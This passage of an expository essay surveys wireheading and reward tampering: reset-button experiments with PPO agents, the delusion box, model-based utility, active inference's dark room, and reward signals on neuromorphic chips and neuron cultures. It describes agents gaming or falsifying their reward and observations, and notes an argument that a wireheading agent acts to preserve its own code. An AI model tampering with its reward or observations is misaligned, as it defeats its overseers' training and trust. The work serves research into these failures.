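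This result surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that at a charge of 0.1, 17 of the 20 agents would keep tampering and only 3 would solve the task. Instead, 7 kept tampering, and all 20 solved it. Metoyer recorded hypotheses before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that many of the failed agents would have partly learned the task before resetting their needs drew them away from it. Only 7 of the 77 agents that had found the goal and later failed showed this pattern. The others had reached the goal by chance and never learned from it.

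Several of the other failed predictions concerned farming, in which the agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again. Metoyer expected farming in both tasks, but no run of the second task ended in it. Another hypothesis was that agents farm because they get into the habit before they discover the goal. If so, starting some agents in the room with the goal should have cut farming to at most 4 runs in 20, but 10 still farmed, compared with 9 without the head start. While a farming agent relieved one need, the other two grew, and when needs grew fastest, the farmers' total reward from their needs was negative.

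These experiments used two small tasks and one algorithm. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents acted almost randomly. Even so, the results reveal a gap in the argument from limited reward, since a limit can remove an agent's incentive to abandon its task without guaranteeing that the agent will learn it.

The limit also applies only to the total. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, argue that an organism can't treat its needs as one sum. In a burning building, an animal that reduced its total need by avoiding the flames, but ignored its need for oxygen, would suffocate. They accept that an agent must eventually compare its options on a single scale, but think it must track each need separately. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*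 (2025) describes a design that goes further, in which independent sub-agents each learn to serve one need and compete to choose the next action. If such an agent reset only its hunger, the hunger sub-agent would stop competing and the others would choose what to do. Tampering with one need would then do less to stop the agent from meeting the rest.

### Is relieving a need ever cheating?

In Everitt and colleagues' terms, Metoyer's reset button tampers with the input to the reward function. We can call this tampering because Metoyer introduced the needs to help the agent with a task. But for an animal, relieving a need such as hunger seems to be the whole purpose of the reward. If a button really did remove an animal's need for food, it is hard to see what pressing it would bypass.

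The puzzle arises because "need" can refer to the body's shortage of energy or to the brain's signal of that shortage. Glucose dripped into a starving animal's blood relieves the shortage, while a drug that only silences its hunger neurons removes the signal and leaves the animal starving. If we judge by what evolution selected the signal for, an animal that gave itself the drug would be wireheading, but one that gave itself the glucose would not. Metoyer's agent has no body, so the numbers that represent its needs don't measure any shortage. Resetting them relieves the only needs the agent has, and it fails only by the standard of the task.

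Animals complicate this further because their reward depends on what they expect food to do for them, and not on what it later does. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a mouthful will relieve a need. If H is the state of the body, K is the true effect of the food and K̂ is the estimate from taste, then

reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body itself moves from H to H + K. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals find food rewarding when they eat it but not when an experimenter injects it into a vein. They also cite a 1969 experiment with thirsty animals. The animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet when the experimenter supplied water by both routes, the animals stopped pecking once they had received a certain total amount, however it was divided.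 Taste determined the reward, and the water itself determined when they had had enough.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to salt. The dopamine response to salt depends on both the animal's need for it and its taste.

Total reward is limited to D₀ only if the reward matches the actual change in the body, so using the estimate removes the limit. Suppose an animal's drive is 10 and a sip of saccharin tastes as if it will reduce the drive by 3. The animal gets a reward of 3, but its drive stays at 10 because saccharin supplies almost no energy. A hundred sips therefore give a total reward of 300. Learning could eventually correct the estimate, but until it does, the animal can repeatedly get as much reward as a meal would give without eating one.

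Like the person with the diet soda, the saccharin drinker is gaming its reward, not tampering with it. It would be tampering if it silenced the signal of its hunger. It could also move the setpoint to wherever its body already was, and its drive would fall to zero without any food. (Keramati and colleagues' account of cocaine addiction has a setpoint that moves, but it moves the other way and leaves the rat needing more.)

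### The delusion box

An agent with no reward signal can still deceive itself. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a small program for the box. The box applies this program, which at first changes nothing, to whatever the environment sends, and the agent observes the result.

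Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Only the first receives a reward.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
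| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

Suppose the reinforcement learning agent can earn an average reward of r̄ per step without the box. It will use the box only once it believes the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use because it would be watching the output of its own program, which can't teach it much about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't fully prove them.

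The reinforcement learning agent can falsify its reward without changing its other observations, so it still sees the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see. This blindness makes them more like people in Nozick's experience machine than like human drug users, since someone who takes cocaine can usually still see the room. Ring and Orseau, however, think it makes them more like drug users.

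Blindness is also dangerous if the environment can alter an agent's code. A prediction-seeking agent then has to keep watching for threats to survive, but everything new it sees risks a wrong prediction. The reinforcement learning agent doesn't face this conflict. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. This supports Byrnes's warning that a wireheading AGI might not sit idle.

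Whether the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are wireheading depends on how closely they must resemble the rat at the lever. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) observes that when an agent has a reward signal, using the delusion box is exactly analogous to the rat pressing the lever, since both actions directly raise the reward. The analogy is not exact for an agent without a reward signal, but Hibbard still considers the box a natural way to extend the idea. This seems right, because all three agents that use the box raise a score by changing the evidence for it. The working definition would need a small change to cover the agents without a reward signal, since it refers to signals that reward or train an agent, and a goal-seeking agent may have only a rule for scoring what it sees.

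The extension does not cover systems that maximise nothing. For example, a network that only strengthens connections between units that fire together would have no quantity that a delusion box could help it maximise.

### Caring about the world behind the observations

All of the agents that use the box score their observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead. The agent learns this model from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the things in it. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, not about what he can currently see. A false picture of happy dogs wouldn't help him, because it would make it harder to know whether they were all right.

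One of his mathematical examples has a hidden switch that stays on or off for four steps and then changes to on or off at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its last action correctly predicted the position of the switch. It can watch the switch through a single sensor, or it can set the sensor's reading itself. If it watches, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of

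(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If it controls the sensor, it loses track of the switch and can only guess, which averages 0.5. So it leaves the sensor alone.

Hibbard's agent has a reason to keep its sensor accurate only because it can't fully predict the world. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would no longer need to observe, so it would lose nothing by falsifying its observations. His agent also has to identify the things its goal refers to in a model it learned for itself. A designer who wants it to look after John Smith's health has to describe John Smith and health well enough for the agent to find them in that model, and the agent fails if nothing matches.

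Hibbard also proves that such an agent won't rewrite its utility function if nothing else can alter its program and it changes itself only for a definite improvement. As in Schmidhuber's remedy, the agent judges the rewrite by its current utility function. But Hibbard's framework leaves out the agent's hardware, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that can edit the model in its memory from which it calculates utility.

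Hibbard thinks his own motives work this way. He predicts from his model of the world that becoming addicted to methamphetamine would make him stop valuing his health and his family, so he doesn't take it. That may explain why many people never start, but people who do become addicted often know the consequences just as well. A person's choices evidently depend on more than a model of the world, as in Byrnes's account of cocaine.

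### Expectations instead of rewards

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, replaces reward with expectations. An agent has a model that assigns probabilities to what it might observe, and it tries to avoid surprise. The surprise of an observation o is

surprise = −ln p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the model gave it. Unlikely observations are more surprising. Surprise is often too hard to calculate exactly, so the agent minimises a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), perception changes the model to fit what the agent observes, and action changes what the agent observes to fit the model.

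Preferences are also expressed as probabilities, as McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley explain in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015). To make an agent seek warmth, a designer gives it a strong expectation of being warm. If the agent gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1, the surprise is 0.11 for warmth and 2.30 for cold. The agent then moves towards a fire because cold is more surprising.

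Surprise may be reward under another name. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the drive in their model is equivalent to surprise, so a hungry animal is in a state that its species rarely occupied. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* makes a similar connection. If this is right, an active inference agent also has needs, described in different notation, and we should expect it to be able to tamper with them.

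### The dark room

A well-known objection to active inference is that the best way to avoid surprise would be to stay in a dark, silent room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes how this could happen in a simulated agent. An agent that minimises its expected free energy and has no other preferences will choose the actions from which it expects to learn least.

One reply is that animals don't expect darkness. As *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020) puts the general idea, an agent is driven towards states that it believes in advance it will visit. Suppose an animal gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and being hungry a probability of 0.1. If it stays in the dark room, it will certainly be hungry, with a surprise of 2.30. If it goes to a kitchen that has food 70% of the time, its average surprise is

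0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.77

so it goes to the kitchen, even though the dark room is more predictable. This answers the objection for animals that have the right expectations. But it does so by giving the expectations the job that reward usually does, and someone still has to explain where they come from.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* mentions the hypothesis that humans evolved to leave dark rooms because doing so helped them survive. A machine has no such history, and the paper argues that any state that happens to give it a high internal reward could be its dark room. The paper's example is a laundry robot that gets a high internal reward from cleaning dirty clothes, so its dark room might be a busy laundry.

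Another reply is to make the agent curious. The FEPS agent avoids the dark room if its designers change one setting so that it prefers actions likely to improve its model. Active inference usually gives some value to information anyway. In effect, it combines the motives of two of Ring and Orseau's agents: the prediction-seeking agent, which would prefer the dark room, and the knowledge-seeking agent, which would avoid it.

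Curiosity can go wrong in the opposite way. Metoyer's paper describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for observations it failed to predict, then gave it a television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning. An agent that valued what it learned, and not just how wrong its predictions were, should eventually lose interest in random pictures.

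An agent that sits in a dark room isn't wireheading in the narrower senses, because it has moved somewhere that suits its sensors and preferences without changing either. Active inference treats this as normal. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) describes agents as able to "author their own sensorium", as people do when they close the curtains. An agent that stays in the dark because its designers forgot to give it an appetite has a badly chosen objective, like the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners.

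### Changing the sensors or the expectations

An active inference agent could reduce surprise more directly by falsifying its observations. Suppose an agent that expects to be warm points a lamp at its thermometer. If its expectations are about the reading, its surprise falls while its body stays cold, and it has built a delusion box. If its expectations are about its body temperature, and it knows what the lamp does, it gains nothing, because it will infer that it is still cold. Hibbard's agents have the same protection, which also fails if the agent's model is wrong.

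Solms and colleagues describe an agent that could be fooled in this way. It has three needs, which it infers from limited sensory signals because it can't observe its body directly. They predict that if a place in its world gave off the signals that had previously led to relief, but no longer provided any, the agent would keep returning there. They compare this to an animal's preference for a place where it received cocaine. Eventually, the agent's unmet needs would grow strong enough to override the misleading signals.

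Solms and colleagues, who are interested in whether such an agent would have feelings, accept that an outside observer could describe this as a hijacked reward signal. But somebody else arranged the false signals, and the agent only drew a reasonable conclusion from them, so it resembles a rat drinking saccharin more than a rat taking cocaine. The comparison makes the agent look safer than it might be. The agent can correct its mistake only because the false signals don't much affect its sense of its needs, and an agent that could also suppress that sense might never leave.

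The other direct method is to change the expectations. If the cold agent came to expect cold with a probability of 0.9, its surprise would fall from 2.30 to 0.11 and it would stop looking for a fire. This corresponds to moving a setpoint, and to tampering with the reward function in Everitt and colleagues' sense. It may be the closest thing to wireheading that active inference allows, because the agent reduces its surprise as much as it would by getting warm, but does so by no longer wanting warmth.

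The difficulty is that agents are supposed to change their expectations. *Active inference* (2019) presents it as an advantage that an agent can learn its preferences from the outcomes it achieves, arguing that achievable outcomes are the ones that keep an agent viable in its environment. That is often true, as when someone who moves to a colder country gets used to the weather. But if a starving animal learned to expect starvation, its death would not surprise it.

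Learning that a room is cold and learning to be content with the cold both reduce surprise, so we can't tell from the amount of surprise which has happened. To distinguish them, a modeller has to mark some of the agent's expectations as preferences and say which of those may change. A designer can do this for a machine, perhaps by fixing its expectations about energy and temperature and letting it learn the rest. For a brain, we face the same problem as with reward, because nothing marks which of its expectations are preferences.

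*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compared two ways of changing a simulated agent with bodily needs. One changed the precision of its senses, which determines how much it relies on them. The other changed its preferences so that it gave more weight to relieving a particular need. In the original eleven layouts, changing the preferences helped the agent survive where it had been struggling but made it less likely to survive where it had been coping, probably because it committed too heavily to one need.

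The two changes were also harder to separate than the theory suggests. Although preferences played no part in the agent's learning rule, an agent with altered preferences went to different places, experienced a narrower range of bodily states, and so learned less about the states outside that range.

In this simulation the experimenters controlled how the agent's senses and preferences changed, and the agent couldn't alter either to make itself less surprised. A direct test of wireheading would give it two buttons like Metoyer's, one that falsified its readings and one that changed its preferences to match its current state. If the agent ended up cold and hungry but unsurprised, the experimenters would still have to check whether it had learned to use the buttons or, like most of Metoyer's agents, had failed to learn much.

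## What would wireheading be on neuromorphic hardware or in cultured neurons?

Neuromorphic chips learn by rules that imitate the connections between neurons, and many of these rules include a broadcast signal that works roughly like dopamine. An engineer can identify the signal that drives learning on such a chip, although it may not be a reward. Laboratories have also connected living neurons to simple video games and trained them without a reward in the usual sense. It is hard to say what these neurons could take control of in order to wirehead, or whether they form an agent at all.

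### How a spiking chip learns

Neurons and the units of a neuromorphic chip communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that all look much alike. The best-known learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), depends only on the relative timing of spikes. The connection from one unit to another strengthens if the first fires shortly before the second, within about 20 milliseconds in a typical model, and weakens if the first fires shortly after.

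STDP doesn't depend on whether the result was useful. *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that STDP alone can't solve tasks that have a right answer. A chip that used only STDP would maximise nothing, so it would lack a reward channel in the strongest sense.

Three-factor rules add the missing information. The first two factors are the activity of the two units, which leaves a temporary mark on their connection called an eligibility trace. The third is a signal from elsewhere that turns the mark into a lasting change:

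weight change = learning rate × third factor × eligibility trace

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, and a unit fires just before its neighbour, leaving a trace of 1 on their connection. The trace fades to 37% of its size every second. If a third factor of 1 arrives two seconds later, the trace has faded to 0.14, and the connection strengthens by 0.1 × 1 × 0.14 = 0.014. A connection whose units fired in order five seconds before the third factor arrived gains only 0.0007. If no third factor arrives, neither connection changes.

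This helps with the distal reward problem. A reward usually arrives seconds after the firing that earned it, and many other neurons have fired in the meantime. *Linking STDP and Dopamine action to solve the distal reward problem* (Izhikevich, 2007) models dopamine as a signal that spreads everywhere but mainly changes the connections that earned the reward. Chance pairings leave traces too, but they come before a reward only occasionally, while the pairing that earned the reward comes before it every time. *Example* (Dumas, 2018) recreated one of these simulations with a trace that fades over about a second, as in the calculation above.

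Real connections seem to keep such traces. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015) found that spike timings that normally weaken connections in the mouse hippocampus strengthened them when dopamine arrived afterwards. This is good evidence for the trace but not for the simple formula, in which a positive signal multiplied by a negative trace would still weaken the connection.

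Chips deliver the third factor in different ways. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* describes running Izhikevich's rule on SpiNNaker, a computer made of many small processors. Reward and punishment signals serve as the third factor. Intel's first Loihi chip could broadcast a reward signal. Its successor, Loihi 2, lets designers send different third factors to different neurons.

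That flexibility suits newer learning rules such as e-prop, which Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*. E-prop gives each neuron its own learning signal. Suppose an output is too high by 0.5, and one neuron tends to push it up while another tends to push it down. Their learning signals might be 0.5 and −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and traces of 0.4, e-prop weakens a connection to the first neuron by 0.02 and strengthens one to the second by the same amount. A single broadcast signal would have changed both connections in the same direction.

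Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on a task in which a simulated rodent passes cues on its left and right, then must turn towards the side that had more of them. In one version, the learning signals were zero until the last 150 milliseconds of each 2,250-millisecond trial. The network still learned the task, because slowly fading traces kept a record of the earlier cues. *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* describes the method running on SpiNNaker's successor.

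### Is the third factor a reward channel?

In the simplest three-factor rule, which *Spiking Neural Networks and Their Applications* calls reward-modulated STDP, the third factor is the reward. A chip that uses this rule has a reward channel, because one signal carries the reward and an engineer can tell it apart from every other input.

Suppose such a chip controls a robot, and one of the robot's actions happens to make the third factor jump to 1. Each time the robot takes that action, the connections that produced it strengthen, so the robot takes it more often. This happens even if the robot has no model of its own chip. The robot also doesn't learn to predict the signal, so the connections keep strengthening until they reach the limit the designers set.

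Holding the third factor at 1 all the time would instead turn the rule back into ordinary STDP, because every pairing of spikes would leave a lasting change, whatever it led to. In Dumas's settings, weakening is slightly stronger than strengthening, so neurons that fired at unrelated times would gradually lose their connections. The signal would always be high, but the robot would no longer learn from results to favour one action over another. The working definition of wireheading covers anyone who raises a signal that trains the system, so it doesn't distinguish this robot from the one that learns to trigger the signal, though only the latter resembles a rat pressing a lever.

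The version of e-prop that learns from reward can be tampered with in more places. It multiplies each neuron's own signal by a reward prediction error sent to the whole network. Bellec and colleagues used it to train a simulated network to play the video game Pong with a competitive score. Someone could tamper with this network by raising the reward, holding the prediction error at a set value or changing the signal to a single neuron. Either of the first two would affect the network much as it would affect an animal that learns from prediction errors. Changing one neuron's signal would mistrain that neuron without necessarily raising anything that resembles a reward.

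When e-prop learns from target outputs instead, it has no reward to raise. Its learning signals measure how far the network's outputs are from their targets, so they are zero when the outputs are perfect, and forcing them to zero would stop the learning. The rule also treats the targets as fixed and trains the network only to move its outputs towards them. A learner that tries out actions and repeats the rewarded ones could discover tampering by accident, but this one has no comparable way to discover it.

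Recent work moves further from a single broadcast signal. *Neuro-Vesicles* (2025) notes that many existing models use either one global number, often described as the dopamine level, or a fixed pattern across the neurons. It proposes replacing these with packets that move around the network, so the signal can vary by place and time. *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) explores signals that diffuse, as many chemicals in the brain do. *TESS* (2025) presents a learning rule that avoids passing errors between layers.

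A design with many local signals may still have a reward channel further upstream. If every local signal depends on one score, that score is the reward channel, and an agent that gained control of it would affect all the signals at once. If the signals depend on different quantities, the reward is distributed. With a chip, unlike a brain, the designers can look up which is true.

Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of a neuromorphic chip learning to trigger its own third factor, though it would be fairly easy to attempt. Experimenters could give a chip a simple task and add an action that, like Metoyer's reset button, only raised that third-factor signal. A second chip would receive the same signals at times unrelated to its actions. If only the first chip came to repeat the action at the expense of the task, the cause would be the link between action and signal, not the extra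 signal alone.

### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers have been connecting cultured neurons to machines for decades. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes an early experiment in which a culture learned to keep a simulated aircraft steady. The best-known system of this kind is DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used it to train cortical neurons to play a simplified Pong, as they report in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Some of the neurons came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

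The neurons lay in a single layer on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture through the place and rate of their pulses. Software compared the activity in other regions to move the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same burst at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball restarted in a random direction.

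Kagan and colleagues took this scheme from active inference. If the theory applies to a layer of neurons, the culture should learn to hit the ball because hits keep its input predictable. The software never sent the culture a numerical score for its performance. Cortical cultures also lack the dopamine circuits that reward learning depends on in many animals.

The main experiment compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. Over 101 sessions with mouse cultures and 138 with human ones, rallies grew significantly longer. They did not grow when the chip held no cells, when random noise moved the paddle, or when a culture moved it without receiving signals about the ball's position. The human cultures started worse than most of the controls, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start, but by the end their average rally was longer than that of every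 control. On rallies of more than three hits, though, they significantly beat only the noise control by the end.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual stimulation, others got a silent pause instead, and a third group got no feedback, with the ball bouncing back after a miss and play continuing. Only the cultures that got the usual stimulation improved over time, although those that got silence did better than those that got no feedback.

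These results fit the idea that cultures avoid unpredictability, though one measurement does so less well. Kagan and colleagues used the disorder of the neurons' firing as a proxy for surprise. After a miss, disorder rose more with the silent pause than with random stimulation, yet the cultures learned less with the pause. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not conclusive and offer a second explanation, in which rapid bursts after a hit stabilise the connections that have just been active and random pulses after a miss disrupt them. In that case the stimulation acts much like a third factor, and the culture need not be avoiding anything.

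The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more argument than the data. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean only that the cultures responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) reports a widespread negative reaction among scientists. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the work "super cool" but described the behaviour as simple circuit responses. The cultures also seemed to start over each session, with no robust learning from one day to the next.

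Later work provides stronger evidence of learning. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, used 26 cultures on the CL1, a commercial successor to DishBrain, to steer a simulated creature towards food by its smell. They tried 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings over about 4,000 hours and found 12 that consistently produced learning. The learning appeared again when they tried the settings on different cultures, so it is less likely to be a chance result of testing so many combinations. It disappeared when they scrambled the link between neurons and movements or removed the neurons. The software stayed fixed during each trial, so the change had to come from the cells.

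With these settings, the cultures scored 18% to 25% higher than a standard reinforcement learning program given the same 150 steps to learn from. That is very few steps for such a program, so the comparison is better evidence about early learning than about eventual skill.

Two other results from 2026 are harder to interpret. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that neurons on a CL1 played the shooting game better than random firing did but still often lost. In UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), organoids (small balls of tissue grown from stem cells) learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. They succeeded 46% of the time with training that adapted to their performance and 4.5% with random training.

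*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, an earlier version of the organoid study by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites work in which a hydrogel also improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game. A hydrogel is a lifeless, water-filled material, so improvement alone in such experiments doesn't show that a system has a goal, and a system without a goal can't wirehead.

### What could a culture tamper with?

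If a culture does try to avoid surprise, it could cheat by responding less to stimulation, much as a cleaning robot could turn off its camera to avoid detecting a mess. The DishBrain cultures showed no sign of this, since their average firing rate stayed steady during play. They also couldn't interfere with the software, because their activity could only move the paddle.

Experimenters could give the cultures an easier way to cheat by adding a region of the chip whose activity triggered the burst for a hit, wherever the ball was. A culture that learned to use this region and stopped playing would closely resemble a rat stimulating its own brain through an electrode. But the burst reaches every electrode, so it might make the region fire again directly and keep triggering itself without any learning. To rule this out, the experimenters could move the trigger to another region and see whether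 the culture followed, as in the procedure from *Discovering Agents*.

Even a clear result would leave open whose goal the culture had bypassed. Hitting the ball is the experimenters' goal, and evolution never selected cortical neurons for Pong. Under active inference, a culture plays well because doing so makes its input predictable, so a culture that found another way to get predictable input would be doing the same thing. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) argues that if the assumptions behind DishBrain are right, its design may risk causing artificial suffering. If random stimulation really were unpleasant for the culture, triggering the burst might be closer to pain relief than to cheating.

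Some of the newer systems have a reward, but it is part of the software around the cells. Zhou and colleagues' program computes a number it calls the reward, which is positive when the creature reaches food. A positive number triggers regular bursts, and anything else triggers random pulses. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes a predictable pattern as the reward when a culture responds correctly to a handwritten digit. Someone who fixed Zhou and colleagues' number at 1 would be tampering with a reward in the programmer's sense, but only the stimulation would change for the culture.

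The organoid experiment separates the two even further. Robbins and colleagues used a reinforcement learning program to choose which pairs of neurons to stimulate, and the program favoured pairs whose stimulation had preceded better balancing. It stimulated them only when the pole had fallen and recent attempts had gone worse than the longer-term average. If a fault made the pole always appear upright, the program would record excellent results and stop training the organoid, so if anything had wireheaded, it would be the program rather than the organoid.

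### Proposals for safe neuromorphic AI

Most discussion of the safety of neuromorphic AI concerns machines that borrow the brain's design, whatever chips they run on. Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that attempts to copy a whole human brain might produce neuromorphic AI first, and that this could be an especially unsafe kind of AI because people might build it from mechanisms they only partly understood. O'Reilly and his colleagues disagree. The three-factor rules support both views in part. An engineer can record the third factor on a chip at every moment, which nobody can do for dopamine across a whole brain, but a network trained by thousands of local signals would be much harder to check.

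*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, reviews several approaches, including attempts to infer the purpose of the brain's learning signals. It recommends coordinated work on tools and data, and says that many of the approaches remain speculative. Byrnes's design is more specific about goals but doesn't depend on spiking hardware.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points out that systems that keep learning after their release are hard to certify, because the system in use a year later is not quite the one that passed the test. This problem matters more for these chips than for most current AI. A language model whose training has ended can still look for ways to cheat, but raising its old training signal would no longer change it. A chip that keeps learning in use still responds to its third factor, so tampering with that signal could change the chip's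 behaviour for as long as it is in service. Designers could limit the damage by switching learning off outside supervised periods, but they would lose the adaptability that makes the hardware attractive.
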